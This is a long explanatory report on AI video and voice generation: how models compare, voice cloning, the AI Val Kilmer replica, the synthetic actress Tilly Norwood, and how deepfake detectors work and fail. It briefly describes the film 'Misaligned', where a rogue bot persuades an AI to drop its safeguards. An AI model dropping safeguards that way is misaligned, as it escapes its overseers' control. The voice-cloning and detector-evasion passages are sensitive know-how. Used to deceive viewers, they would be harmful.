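How well this works is disputed. In August 2026, Fang Han, head of the Chinese company Kunlun Tech, said that the industry had solved character consistency, long narratives and visual continuity, according to 经济参考报's *融资密集落地 AI视频大模型竞速商业化* (2026). Kunlun sells AI-made short dramas, so he has a commercial interest in the claim. Three months later, journalists compared Seedance 2.5, Kling 4.0, Wan 3.0 and a smaller rival, Vidu Q4 Preview, in DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*. They gave each system the same pictures of three characters and several props for a quarrel at a fruit stall.

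All four models made continuity errors within 15 seconds. Seedance lost an electric scooter and turned a horseshoe magnet into a round one. Kling changed the colour of a weighing scale and the number on its display. Vidu got the parasol wrong. Wan reproduced the props best, but the flesh of its watermelon changed from white to red.

The reported mistakes in that scene involve objects, not faces, so Fang's claim seems better supported for characters than for continuity in general. But the journalists also mention users' complaints that a lead actor's face still changes between shots.

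### Generating speech with the picture

Early generators produced silent clips, and a second program added sound or adjusted the lips. Joint generation produces picture and sound at the same time. A separate autoencoder compresses the sound, the software adds noise to both sound and picture, and the network learns to remove it from both. Because real speakers close their lips to say a "p", a network trained on sound and picture together can learn to match lip movements to speech without being given a rule about lips.

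Leotta and colleagues describe two designs. A model called daVinci-MagiHuman runs everything through a single stream. LTX-2.3 has two streams of unequal size, one for picture and one for sound. Such streams exchange information through attention. The unequal sizes make sense because sound needs far fewer tokens. If an audio encoder produced 25 codes a second, five seconds of speech would take 125 tokens, compared with 75,600 for the picture.

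With joint generation, the model also determines how a line sounds, including where the pauses fall. A user can ask for a weary voice, but a written prompt gives only crude control over the delivery. The user can instead supply an audio reference, a recording of someone speaking the line as it should sound.

### Cloning a voice

Voice cloning generates speech in a real person's voice, with words the person never recorded. In one common design, a speaker-recognition network reduces a sample of the voice to a vector, much as a face-recognition network does with a photograph. A second network combines the vector with the new text and produces a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. A third network, the vocoder, turns the spectrogram into sound.

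Many newer systems borrow the method of chatbots. An audio encoder turns speech into a sequence of codes from a fixed list, typically a few dozen time steps per second in place of 24,000 or more raw measurements. The network then predicts the codes a₁ to a_n of the new speech one after another:

p(a₁, …, a_n | text, sample) = product over i of p(a_i | a₁, …, a_{i−1}, text, sample)

The network is trained on recordings that usually keep the same voice from start to finish. When it is given a voice sample as the beginning of a recording, the most likely continuation is therefore the same speaker reading the new text. The accent often carries over, and the echo of the room can also carry over.

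In a third approach, voice conversion, an actor speaks the line and the software replaces their voice with another person's but keeps the timing and emphasis. It is the audio equivalent of a face swap, and it gives a director much more control than typed text does.

A few seconds of calm speech are enough to make a recognisable clone of a voice, but they contain little evidence of how the speaker shouts, whispers or laughs. The network generates those sounds using what it learned from other people. More recordings help, particularly ones with a wide emotional range, so an actor with a long career is easier to imitate well than a private person with a few voice messages.

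Cloning has also become one step in longer automated processes. *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (深眸财经, 2026) describes an experiment in which the video maker Nate Herk used one open-ended instruction to ask OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra to make a YouTube video about its own release. The model researched and wrote the script, then used other tools to produce a cloned voice-over and a digital presenter, and edited the result.

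### The current systems

Several companies released new generators in the second half of 2026.

| System | Company | Released | Longest clip in one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | ByteDance | July 2026 | 30 seconds |
| Wan 3.0 | Alibaba | August 2026 | 30 seconds |
| Vidu Q4 Preview | Shengshu | October 2026 | 16 seconds |
| Kling 4.0 | Kuaishou | October 2026 | 30 seconds |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | Google | November 2026 | 15 seconds |

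Google still offers Veo, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni* page now lists it among the specialised models. Oberoi (2026) writes in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* that the previous Omni version limited clips to ten seconds, and that users can now revise a clip repeatedly without starting again. Google also cut the price by 30%. DoNews reports that the new version debuted at the top of two rankings based on viewers' preferences. OpenAI's Sora had been closed for half a year by November, when 深眸财经 reported signs of a return.

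Such rankings use Elo scores, a chess rating system in which the gap between two scores predicts how often one side wins. In August 2026, the best closed model that Shykula and colleagues used had 1,221 points, and the best open model they used had 1,120. On the usual scale, viewers would prefer the closed model about 64% of the time. *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that an open-weights model had reached the top three by November, and describes built-in sound as a baseline expectation.

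### Long takes and continuity

Kling 4.0 can generate a 30-second single take, which is longer than most shots in a modern film, so its clips are long enough to edit like ordinary footage. In *可灵4.0深夜上线，支持30秒一镜到底，熟悉的可灵回来了*, the blogger 数字生命卡兹克 (2026) tested it with a single-take chase through a city. The character ran, knocked over a fruit stall and fell against a cardboard box, which bent under the weight. The blogger was impressed, and noted that creators previously had to generate a few seconds at a time, choose the best clips and join them.

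To make scenes that last longer than a single shot, the systems extend existing clips. Kling can extend a clip to two minutes. ByteDance Seed says that repeated extensions can lengthen a Seedance clip to several minutes while keeping characters and settings consistent, but the fruit-stall test suggests that an editor should check the props.

Video models can also miss steps in long instructions. Journalists at DoNews asked several models for a dance of nine steps in a fixed order. Seedance and Wan essentially performed them all, and Vidu fitted them into 16 seconds but garbled the writing on a sign. Kling left out a step. Hardly anyone would notice that in a dance video, but in a drama the missing step might be one the plot depends on, such as a character hiding a letter.

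### Physical contact

Video models still often make errors when depicting contact between bodies and objects. In its version of an office fight, Seedance produced a convincing slap, with the cheek deforming under the hand. Vidu gave a pair of flying glasses an extra arm, Kling showed clear lenses breaking into black splinters, and Wan replaced the slap with a punch.

Eating was harder still, and none of the four systems properly wound spaghetti around a fork. In Vidu's clip, the pasta did not wind on the plate but appeared neatly coiled when the fork came up.

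The journalists also tested the models on a Newton's cradle, a row of hanging steel balls in which striking the ball at one end makes the ball at the other end swing out. Kling did this well and Seedance was only a little slow, but Vidu's balls overlapped and began to fly about after five seconds, and Wan's were wrong from the start. The flow-matching loss contains no term for momentum or for the number of balls. It rewards resemblance to real footage, and a network can match that footage very closely on average while getting the physics of a particular collision wrong.

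These results are a poor basis for choosing which system to buy. DoNews describes only one clip per system for each prompt, and different starting noise might have changed the ranking. The failures are more informative, because they appeared in all four systems and in actions as common as eating.

### Directing a generated actor

The DoNews test most relevant to entertainment was a piece of acting. In 15 seconds, a poor man in tears discovers that he has won the lottery, rejoices, sees that the ticket has expired, and ends with a bitter smile. The prompt specified the timing of each change to the second.

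The systems did surprisingly well. The journalists thought Seedance had the best control of the face, down to the twitching corners of the mouth. Kling twisted the face too much at the moment of joy. In Vidu's version, the hands began to shake too early, but the eyes went convincingly blank at the end. The last smile in Wan's version looked more resigned than bitter.

After such a take, a human actor would get a note and try again, keeping what had worked. A generator that starts again from new noise may correct the smile but lose the tears. Some of the newest systems reduce this problem: Seedance can edit a chosen stretch of time, and Google promises to preserve whatever the user does not ask to change. Otherwise, the user has to pay for another attempt. A 30-second take costs 36 yuan at Wan 3.0's highest listed price, so if one take in ten is usable, the scene costs 360 yuan on average.

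The surest way to get a particular performance is to have somebody act it. Kling accepts a video of a person performing and uses it to guide the generated character's expression and movement. Even if the character's face is invented, a real actor supplies the timing and much of the expression, as in a reenactment.

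## How film, television and advertising use these methods

Productions use these methods either to alter an actor's performance or to avoid needing one. Software altered the actors' performances in *Here* and the English version of *Watch the Skies*. In *Here*, Tom Hanks and Robin Wright kept parts that a conventional production might have divided between younger and older actors. The cast of *Watch the Skies* dubbed their own lines into English, so the distributor did not need the usual voice actors.

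*As Deep as the Grave* and Tilly Norwood are harder cases. The film will show Val Kilmer in a part he never acted, and Norwood's face is not that of a real person.

| Production | What software generated | What people performed | Who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Here* | Younger faces | All the scenes | The actors, who took part in the shoot |
| *Watch the Skies*, English version | Lip movements to match the English | All the scenes and the new dialogue | The original cast |
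| *As Deep as the Grave* | Kilmer's character at several ages | The scenes filmed with the rest of the cast | Kilmer's estate, for a fee |
| Tilly Norwood | The character's face and body | Some of the acting, by its creator | No performer, because the face is invented |

### Val Kilmer in *As Deep as the Grave*

*As Deep as the Grave* is an independent film about Ann and Earl Morris, archaeologists who worked in the American Southwest in the 1920s. Coerte Voorhees wrote and directed it, and his brother John produced it. They had cast Val Kilmer as Father Fintan, a Catholic priest and Native American spiritualist. The character has tuberculosis and moved to the region for its dry climate, according to The Journal's *Val Kilmer to return to the big screen via AI* (2026).

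The brothers built much of the story around the priest, Father Fintan. Shooting began in New Mexico in the autumn of 2020, with many interruptions during the pandemic, and Kilmer withdrew at the last minute because of his health. According to the Daily Herald's *AI-rendered Val Kilmer debuts in ‘As Deep as the Grave’ trailer* (2026), the brothers did not want to recast the part, so they shot the film without the character. They later decided that the story needed the priest and approached Kilmer's children, Mercedes and Jack.

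The family supplied many pictures of the young Kilmer from his archive. Lang (2026), in *Val Kilmer resurrected by AI in new film*, reports that the production also used recordings of his voice, and footage from his last years so that the character could age over several decades. Coerte Voorhees studied Kilmer's old films, watching *Heat* ten times, and checked details as small as a mole on the jaw. He still had trouble keeping the character's age consistent. Until shortly before one clip came out, Kilmer looked a little older in some shots than in others.

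The brothers did not explain the technical process when they presented the first trailer in April 2026, so it is unclear whether a stand-in acted any of the scenes for the software to copy. Their later remarks suggest that the software supplied much of the acting. They told Vanity Fair that they had made new scenes of Kilmer entirely with AI, including some in which his character speaks a 1920s form of Navajo, a language Kilmer did not know. Coerte Voorhees also said he had learned to "let the AI do as much of it on its own as possible" because its ideas were often better than his.

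That is hard to reconcile with his brother's claim that the technology makes the performance "as true as possible to what Val wanted for this character". A model trained on many films can produce a gesture that looks right for Kilmer, but it has no information about how he meant to play this priest. The director was more careful at the trailer's launch, where he said that Kilmer had "influenced" the result but did not call it a Kilmer performance.

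The brothers also compared the replica to an actor playing a historical figure, as Kilmer played Jim Morrison in *The Doors*, but the comparison is weak. People who saw *The Doors* knew they were watching Kilmer's interpretation of Morrison, and could praise or blame him for it. Father Fintan has Kilmer's own face and voice, but Kilmer made none of the acting choices.

In April and again in August, Coerte Voorhees said Kilmer's replica would be on screen for about an hour and 17 minutes. The August cut ran to more than three hours, so the replica would have appeared in at most about two fifths of it. The A.V. Club's *Cinematic necromancers say AI Val Kilmer could be "an Avatar moment"* (2026) said in December that he was still editing the film down, reportedly from four and a half hours, so the final figure may be quite different.

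### Who agreed to the replica

Kilmer's estate agreed to the replica for a fee. Under SAG-AFTRA guidance quoted by AP, an authorised representative or the union must consent if the actor did not do so before death. The filmmakers say they followed the union's guidelines. Mercedes Kilmer said her father had always looked at new technologies "with optimism as a tool to expand the possibilities of storytelling".

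It is less clear whether Kilmer himself consented. Outlaw (2026), in *Full Scene of AI-Generated Val Kilmer Called "Impressive" By Some*, writes that the actor approved the performance, and John Voorhees has spoken of a celebrity "who's given his consent to be an AI character". But at the trailer launch, the brothers said that Kilmer had signed on to play the part in person and that they had raised the idea of a replica with his children.

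Val Kilmer was open to the technology. After throat cancer and two tracheotomies took his natural voice, he had a software company recreate it, and the makers of *Top Gun: Maverick* altered his voice digitally. These facts make it believable that he would have liked the idea of a synthetic performance, but they are not consent to a film made after his death. He was alive for the earlier projects and could object to anything that sounded wrong. A dead actor cannot reject a take, so the estate has to judge the performance as well as approve the contract.

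### What the replica cost

John Voorhees put the cost of the technology in "the thousands", presumably of dollars. Current prices for video generators make this plausible. At Wan 3.0's highest listed price of 1.2 yuan a second, an hour and 17 minutes of video would cost about 5,500 yuan. If one take in ten were usable, the total would be about 55,000 yuan, or roughly 8,000 dollars. The brothers may have used other tools.

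The figure is very unlikely to include the estate's fee, and it probably leaves out most of the labour, since Coerte Voorhees spent most of a summer on Kilmer's scenes. It also doesn't show how much the production saved, because the brothers have not published the cost of the alternative, which was to bring cast and crew back to New Mexico.

Joy Press notes in Vanity Fair that the production saved money by not having to pay a crew for a week in New Mexico, and that a replica might now earn the same fee as a performer who turns up in person. Most of the saving, then, probably did not come from the star. If this is typical, a rule that makes replicas as expensive as actors will protect the star's income but do much less for the camera operators, drivers and minor actors who would have worked on the same scenes.

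### How viewers received it

The film has not been released. The producers first hoped to release it in 2026, but ABC News' *AI-generated Val Kilmer featured in new clip for upcoming film* (2026) gives 2027 as the expected date. Streaming companies had met the brothers by August, but the film still had no buyer.

So far the public has seen the trailer, a clip of nearly seven minutes released in August, and a three-minute clip released in December. The December scene, set in 1889, is a demanding test because Kilmer's character appears half-naked in full daylight, fights, speaks and has several close-ups. Outlaw found the picture coherent, without the extra fingers and misplaced limbs of earlier generated video.

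Some viewers who commented online said they would not have known the difference if nobody had told them. Another called the scene impressive but the acting "empty and soulless", and one had no interest in what a computer version of a beloved actor could do. The A.V. Club called the digital Kilmer a "hollow mimic". Critics of Peter Cushing's replica in *Rogue One* mostly complained that it looked artificial, but critics of Kilmer's seem to object more to the acting and to the project itself.

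These comments are weak evidence of how a general audience would react. The commenters chose to respond and knew how the scene had been made, and many probably already had an opinion about AI in films. The clips are also a favourable sample, because the director picked the August scenes himself and worked on them until they were consistent. Ten minutes of footage is too short to show whether viewers will believe in the character for more than an hour, when small faults in expression have time to add up.

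A better test would show the same scene to two groups and tell only one of them that the actor was generated. If both groups disliked the acting equally, the performance would be at fault. If only the informed group disliked it, better software would not help much, because viewers would be reacting to what they had been told. The producers could not easily avoid that reaction, since Kilmer's death is well known and their publicity depends on the replica.

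The publicity also makes early interest a poor guide to demand. In an April review of the trailer, The A.V. Club argued that hardly anyone would be paying attention to a film about an early archaeologist without the generated Kilmer. That is probably true, so even good ticket sales in 2027 might reflect curiosity about one of the first such performances and would be weak evidence of demand for later ones.

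### How Particle6 made Tilly Norwood

Eline van der Velden, a Dutch performer and producer who studied physics in London before founding the production company Particle6, created Tilly Norwood. The character appeared on Instagram in July 2025 and debuted in a comedy sketch that month. It drew little hostility until September, when van der Velden said at an industry meeting in Zurich that talks with talent agencies were well advanced. Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that several agents were interested in signing the character.

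In the trade-press interview *Tilly is my Mickey Mouse*, Priestley reports that van der Velden created Norwood with publicly available tools and needed almost 2,000 attempts to get the character right, partly because the generators of the time did not keep a face consistent. She wanted a character who looked British and had a name to match. The design took months, and the personality and backstory took several months more.

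Van der Velden uses two methods to direct Norwood. She types a prompt, which may not produce a good take, or acts the scene herself and has the software lay Norwood over her performance. When she acts a scene, Van der Velden, a trained performer, supplies the timing and expressions, much as Guy Henry did for Cushing, although the audience never sees her face. The usual description of Norwood as an actress with no human being behind her therefore doesn't fully fit these scenes.

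It also makes the character harder to classify. SAG-AFTRA's definition of a synthetic performer excludes characters with a live performer's voice, so it could cover Norwood in a scene where her voice is generated but not in one where van der Velden voices her, even though viewers would notice no change.

### The union's objection and the company's reply

SAG-AFTRA responded within days of the Zurich meeting. According to TheWrap, the union said that Norwood "is not an actor" but a character generated by a computer program, and that it opposed replacing human performers with synthetic ones. It accused the makers of using "stolen performances to put actors out of work". The actress Emily Blunt called the character "terrifying" and urged the agencies to stop, according to Good Morning America.

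In December 2025, when an interviewer reminded van der Velden of her earlier wish to make Norwood the next Scarlett Johansson or Natalie Portman, she replied that replacing actors was "absolutely not my plan". She also argued that the creative industries should take control of the technology before the tech industry sets the rules. In March 2026, Particle6 released a music video in which Norwood sings about the backlash, and van der Velden said that people were taking it "far too seriously".

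It is reasonable to take a founder's ambitions seriously, though, when she is also negotiating with talent agencies. Agencies find work for their clients, and another actress could do most of the work they find for actresses.

The two sides in the dispute over theft are partly talking about different things. Particle6's *Frequently Asked Questions* denies that the company steals other people's work and says its projects use no existing intellectual property or data without consent and payment. That may well be true of the pictures and scripts Particle6 supplies. But the same page says the company relies on third-party platforms and builds no tools of its own. Van der Velden told Priestley that such tools learn to shape a face from "billions and billions" of pieces of data.

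Particle6 did not choose the data used to train the generator, so it can hardly guarantee that every actor in that data agreed. Its assurance therefore does not address the union's main complaint, which is about that training. The company has a better case on likeness. Van der Velden says she wanted an original character and avoided copying anyone.

### *Misaligned*

Particle6 announced Norwood's first feature film, *Misaligned*, on 6 July 2026. ABC News' *AI-generated 'actress' Tilly Norwood making feature film debut in 'Misaligned'* (2026) describes it as a comedy-drama set in a digital world called the "Tillyverse". Norwood plays an AI who has no body or childhood and can access only other people's experiences. A rogue bot persuades her to drop her safeguards and develop desires of her own. As she becomes more human, she grows famous and ashamed that she was built from the whole of humanity.

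The plot turns the union's complaint into a joke. It is a sensible choice for a first film because a slightly wrong expression matters less when the character is supposed to be artificial, and nobody has to pretend that Norwood is a real woman. A success would show that audiences can enjoy a generated character in a comedy about AI, but not whether they would accept the same face as a nurse or a grieving mother.

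The film was in early development in July. At the end of September, a Los Angeles television station interviewed the character, whose answers included "I've actually already made my feature film debut". NBC News' *AI-generated actress on film debut and Hollywood backlash* (2026) nevertheless described the film as upcoming. A promotional character's banter is poor evidence of a release date, and for the claim to be true, a full-length film would have had to go from early development to completion in under three months.

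Particle6 plans to make *Misaligned* as a hybrid production with film and television professionals, and has retrained its own team of more than 30 people, according to IBC, a trade publication for broadcasters. Van der Velden said that AI can support high-quality narrative films "but only with substantial amounts of human craft, skill, judgement, and time".

### Effects on performers' work

Particle6 and the Voorhees brothers both argue that cheaper production will lead to more films. Particle6 says AI makes it possible to produce projects that no broadcaster would otherwise have commissioned, which should create more roles. Coerte Voorhees says that his friends feel lucky to make one film or pilot a year, and that filmmakers using AI will be able to make ten features.

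Whether making more films with generation helps actors depends on how many days of acting each film still needs. If a generated film employs actors for a tenth as many days as a conventional one, a director who goes from one conventional film a year to ten generated ones provides the same amount of acting work. This assumes all ten find an audience. Viewers have limited time, so some of the new films would take viewers, and eventually money, from conventional productions.

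John Voorhees, one of the brothers, expects filming on a set with a human cast and crew to become "a niche, bespoke thing, like theater productions". This is partly salesmanship, since he is promoting a film made with AI, but the forecast is discouraging for actors and hard to reconcile with the idea that AI will mostly add work.

Van der Velden says that AI production takes "about half the time, half the cost" of traditional production, though she was speaking generally and gave no budget for a particular film. If the claim is even roughly right, a broadcaster with a small budget would have a strong reason to try it. Particle6 already sells films, television and branded content to broadcasters and brands. A short advertisement is easier to make than a feature because the character has to stay consistent for only a few shots.

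The jobs lost in the two best-known cases are difficult to count. The Voorhees brothers first shot their film without Father Fintan, so the replica did not replace an actor already cast in the part. They could still have hired an actor later, and a conventional production would probably also have cast a younger man for the scenes set in 1889. In *Misaligned*, the character is an AI, but human actors have played artificial people for decades, including Haley Joel Osment in *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*.

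Particle6 says every production still needs people, including actors, directors, writers, editors and designers. But if performance capture becomes the normal way to direct a generated character, one skilled performer could play several parts in the same film, and a producer could replace her between films without the audience knowing. She would still be paid to act, but she would find it much harder to become famous, and fame is what enables successful actors to negotiate higher pay.

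## How detectors look for traces of generation

People outside a production usually have only the finished video to judge whether an actor really played a scene. A detector uses the same video to score how likely it is that a clip was generated or altered, based on traces that differ between cameras and generators.

### From video to score

Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, describe a commercial detector made by their company, BitMind. Its model for videos of people works in five steps:

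1. The software decodes the video and picks about 16 frames.
2. A face finder crops each frame to the face and a small margin.
3. Neural networks turn the crops into features, lists of numbers that describe the picture much as a latent code does.
4. A final layer turns the features of each short group of frames into a score between 0 and 1.
5. The software combines the group scores into one score for the video, giving more weight to the most decisive ones.

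The user then sets a threshold, such as 0.5, and treats every video above it as fake.

Sixteen frames may be enough to detect a fake in a short clip where the face is fake throughout. A two-hour film has 172,800 frames, and a sample of sixteen would probably miss a replica that appears in only a few shots. An analyst would have to score the film shot by shot.

BitMind's scores are the raw output of its networks, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the video is fake. Miyachi and Uys found that the scores were much less reliable as probabilities after heavy compression.

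### AUROC and equal error rate

Suppose a detector gives four fake videos scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and four real ones 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The fake has the higher score in 14 of the 16 possible pairs of one fake and one real video, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 87.5%. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector misses one of the four fakes and flags one of the four real videos. The two error rates are the same, so the equal error rate is 25%. An AUROC well below 50% means the detector tends to rank real videos as more suspicious than fakes.

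A detector can have a good AUROC and still perform poorly at the thresholds people need. On deepfake videos that circulated in 2024, BitMind's detector had an AUROC of 82.2%, but it caught only 24% of the fakes when its threshold was set to flag 1% of real videos. On a site with 99,000 real videos and 1,000 fakes, that setting would catch 240 fakes and wrongly flag 990 real videos, so about four in five flagged videos would be real.

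The ranking of detectors can also change with the metric used. In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested 18 detectors. D3 had the highest AUROC, 69%, but at a 1% false-alarm rate it caught only about 1% of fakes, no better than guessing. WaveRep had a lower AUROC, 64%, but caught 14% of fakes at the same false-alarm rate.

A detector's threshold for flagging a clip as fake may also fail on footage from a new source. In *Where the Real Clips Came From*, Cakiroglu, Lu and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for several detection methods so that each flagged 5% of the real clips in its training benchmark. Each method flagged at least 15% of the real clips in at least one other collection. Resetting the threshold on real videos from that collection brought the rate back to about 5%, but the methods then caught fewer fakes. A studio would therefore need to set the threshold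 using its own footage, including shots with ordinary colour grading and effects.

### Seams and fine patterns in single frames

The boundary around a swapped face may show a slight change in sharpness, colour or noise. Face X-ray, a detector from 2020, learns to find that boundary. A later method, self-blended images, makes its training examples from real photographs alone. It creates two slightly different versions of one photograph and blends the face from one into the other. The network then learns to recognise the boundary without depending on the faults of any particular face-swapping program.

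A text-to-video generator creates the face and the rest of the frame together, so there is no seam between them to detect. *ExposeAnyone* (Shiohara, Yamasaki and Golyanik, 2026) reports that on Sora 2 clips of real people, Face X-ray had an AUROC of 22.9% and the self-blending detector 47.2%.

Leotta and colleagues tested 12 face-based detectors that did very well on older face swaps, and found that AUROC fell by an average of 27 points on wholly generated people. They retrained nine of the detectors on generated people, and seven reached 96% or more. But after retraining, one of them, AltFreezing, fell from 98.6% to 65.5% on the older fakes. The traces of a swapped face and those of a generated person apparently have little in common, so a detector for film and television needs training on both.

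Other single-frame methods measure frequency patterns. Any picture can be described as a sum of light and dark patterns, from broad shading to detail that changes at every pixel. When a decoder enlarges a small latent code into a full picture, it can leave a faint, regular pattern in the fine detail. Cameras leave their own patterns, which a generated frame may not contain. *Latent Advection Deficit* (2026) lists two that forensic methods use: the fixed noise of a particular sensor and the traces of how the camera fills in missing colour values.

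Video compression saves space mainly by discarding fine detail, so it removes much of this evidence. Liu and colleagues repeatedly re-encoded clips with settings that imitate social media platforms, and within five rounds the AUROC of WaveRep, a detector that relies on fine detail, fell from 93% to nearly 50%. A studio's master file should preserve these traces much better than a trailer that users have reposted several times.

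Even in a good copy, movement makes the patterns harder to measure because it also changes the frequencies, according to *SpecSem-Net* (2026). Ordinary camera faults can also look like signs of generation. Liu and colleagues therefore included real footage with colour fringes, heavy noise, autofocus that keeps searching for focus, and the skewed shapes that some sensors produce when objects move fast. A generator with a new decoder may also leave a different or weaker pattern.

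### Adapting large pretrained models

A detector trained from nothing on one collection of fakes tends to memorise the faults of the generators in that collection. Many recent detectors therefore start with a large vision model that already represents pictures well. CLIP, for example, learned to match pictures with captions. The simplest approach leaves all its weights unchanged and trains only a final layer:

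score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·f + b))

Here f is the list of features that CLIP computes for a frame, and training sets only the weights w and the number b.

A method called Effort changes slightly more of the network. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) applied it in *VAE Rhythm* to a model with 96 tables of 1,024 by 1,024 weights. The method splits each table into 1,024 components in order of strength, freezes the strongest 1,023 and trains only the weakest. This leaves about 200,000 adjustable numbers, compared with about 100 million weights in the tables. With so few numbers to adjust, the network should keep most of its general knowledge and be less able to memorise one generator's faults.

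The adjustable part still learns from examples, and what it learns may not apply to a new generator. After training on clips from a single generator, Effort averaged an AUROC of 92.5% on 11 closed systems in one benchmark, but 70.4% on ten generators from 2025 and 2026. In Liu and colleagues' test, two CLIP-based detectors scored below 50% on HunyuanVideo 1.5. The researchers concluded that this generator leaves a distinctive trace that those detectors pick up but associate with real video.

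BitMind retrains its detectors continually to keep up with new generators. It runs an open competition in which some participants supply new generated media and others submit detectors, with new test material about every four hours. On videos from generators that an early version had not been trained on, later versions raised the AUROC from 86.4% to 93.6%. This suggests that fresh examples help, but it does not show that the system can detect a generator's videos before any of them are available for training.

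Flexible detection models can also learn differences between real and generated clips that have nothing to do with generation. A compressed video file stores some frames whole and others as changes from neighbouring frames. Cakiroglu and colleagues counted the frames of each type without decoding any pictures, and these counts alone separated the real and generated clips of GenVidBench, a large benchmark, with an AUROC of 99.9%. The counts largely reflected how the benchmark's creators had assembled it, since a typical real clip had 250 frames and a typical generated one had 16.

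Re-encoding every clip in the same way and limiting its length removes most of the clues that encoding and length give about its source. A detector can still learn from differences in how people filmed, cut and compressed the real clips, because those differences remain in the pixels. A high benchmark score may therefore partly measure how well a detector recognises the source of a clip.

### Inconsistencies over time

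A generated video may flicker, change texture suddenly or show unnatural movement even if each frame looks right. Temporal detectors compare frames to find such faults. FTCN limits each spatial filter to a single point, so its network can learn little about shapes within a frame and must rely on changes over time. AltFreezing alternately freezes the weights that process space and those that process time, which makes the network learn both spatial and temporal features.

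D3 needs no training on fakes. A pretrained model turns each frame into a list of features f_t, and D3 examines how their rate of change itself changes:

(f_{t+1} − f_t) − (f_t − f_{t−1})

If a feature has the values 2, 4 and 6 in three consecutive frames, its second-order change is 0 because it rises by 2 each time. If the values are 2, 4 and 9, it rises by 2 and then by 5, so the second-order change is 3. Over a whole clip, these second-order changes can behave differently in real and generated videos, even when every frame looks natural.

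Better generators make such differences smaller, partly because attention across a whole clip reduces flicker. Sun and colleagues add that companies tune their models to viewers' preferences, which tends to remove the faults viewers notice. On the Sora 2 clips, FTCN's AUROC was 40.3% and AltFreezing's was 27.3%.

Differences in frame rate can also skew the results of temporal methods. ReStraV measures how straight a path a video's features follow over time, but its sampling repeats frames when a clip runs at fewer than 12 frames a second. On GenVidBench, the generated clips typically ran at 10 frames a second and the real ones at 30. When Cakiroglu and colleagues converted everything to 8 frames a second, ReStraV's AUROC fell from 85% to 60%. Its features could distinguish two collections of real video almost as well, at 59%. Much of its earlier success probably came from the repeated frames.

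### The rhythm of a video decoder

The November 2026 paper by Sun and colleagues uses an invisible trace left by the decoder. Many video autoencoders, including Wan's, group frames in fours. The decoder rebuilds some frames in each group better than others, so quality rises and falls slightly with a frame's position in the group. Cameras do not group frames this way. The researchers call the pattern VAE Rhythm, after the variational autoencoder.

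One detection method passes a suspect clip through the autoencoder of the video generator Wan 2.1, even if another system may have generated the clip. It reconstructs 13 frames starting at frame 0, then 13 starting at frame 1, and so on for 24 starting points. If the clip came from a similar decoder, its groups of frames line up with those of the Wan autoencoder at every fourth starting point, and the reconstruction error dips there.

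Some frames are simply harder to reconstruct than others, so the software compares each error with the average error for the same frame across all the stretches that contain it:

r(k) = [1 / ((W − 1)·Ē)] × sum over j from 1 to W − 1 of [e(k, j) − ē(k + j)]

Here k is the starting point, W is the length of the stretch, and e(k, j) is the error in frame j of that stretch. The average error for that frame of the video is ē(k + j), and Ē is the average of all the errors. The sum omits the first frame of each stretch because the autoencoder treats it differently. The final score is the share of the variation in r(k) that repeats at the expected interval, usually every four starting points.

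Several controls support the explanation. Real clips took on the rhythm when the researchers passed them through Wan's autoencoder, and the score separated the processed clips from the originals with an AUROC of 90%. With ordinary re-encoding instead, the AUROC was about 49%. Removing the first two frames of a generated clip shifted the rhythm by two positions, as expected from the grouping.

The researchers examined 39 variants of 31 generators and could compare 36 of them properly with real clips. The score was better than chance for 34, but its strength varied widely:

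| Generator | AUROC, scan at up to 480p | AUROC, scan at up to 720p |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2, text-to-video | 94.7% | 98.8% |
| Sora | 90.4% | 84% |
| Kling 3.0 | 87.2% | 88.2% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 73.5% | 78.5% |
| Seedance 2.5 | 66.5% | 67.6% |
| Veo 3.1 | 57.9% | 73.4% |
| Gen-2 | 30.7% | 26% |

Some of these figures are slightly inflated because Sun and colleagues chose a different interval for Kling 3.0 and two other systems after looking at their curves. With one rule for every system, the AUROC was 76.2% on the same ten recent generators on which Effort had performed poorly. This was still 5.8 points above Effort, the best of the 15 trained detectors compared. For the median generator, a threshold that flags 5% of real clips would catch only 34% of the generated ones.

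The rhythm is therefore more useful as additional evidence. Sun and colleagues convert a detector's score s_d and the rhythm score s_c to a common scale, written z, which measures how far each lies above typical real videos. They then add them:

combined score = z(s_d) + max(0, z(s_c))

A strong rhythm raises the combined score, but a weak one does not lower it. This is sensible because the rhythm fades in nearly static scenes, such as a close-up of an actor listening, and strong compression or a change of frame rate can weaken it. Adding rhythm to the score raised the AUROC of all 19 tested detectors on the ten recent generators by 6.7 to 23.7 points.

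The test with real clips also suggests a risk of false positives in film. If a restoration tool used a similar autoencoder to clean up an old film, a scene that actors really played could acquire the rhythm. Conversely, if an effects artist generated only a face and left the rest of the frame as the camera recorded it, the error measured over the whole picture would come mostly from real footage, and the rhythm would probably be weaker.

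Sun and colleagues argue that developers have no reason to remove a trace that nobody can see. Their argument is weaker now that they have published a method for finding the trace, because anyone who wants to avoid detection has a motive to disrupt it. A company could also alter the trace unintentionally by changing its decoder for other reasons.

### How one known person moves

If a video appears to show a particular person, a detector can compare it with real footage of that person, without needing examples of the generator's faults. *CUPID* (Affatato, Mandelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes detectors that need separate training for each person from those that learn a general description of identity and then compare a suspect video with reference videos. The second kind accepts a video as real if its similarity to the references reaches a chosen threshold.

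Some detectors compare a person's facial texture, shape, movement or voice with reference footage. *Referee* (2025), for example, checks both face and voice. *MOTIF* (Affatato, Mandelli and colleagues, 2026) used a 3D face model and found that shape alone gave an average AUROC of 90.4%, compared with 90.6% for shape, expression and head movement together. This suggests that some detectors said to recognise how a person moves may depend heavily on what the person looks like. But the software fits the face model to each frame separately, and the researchers suspect that the shape values include some movement.

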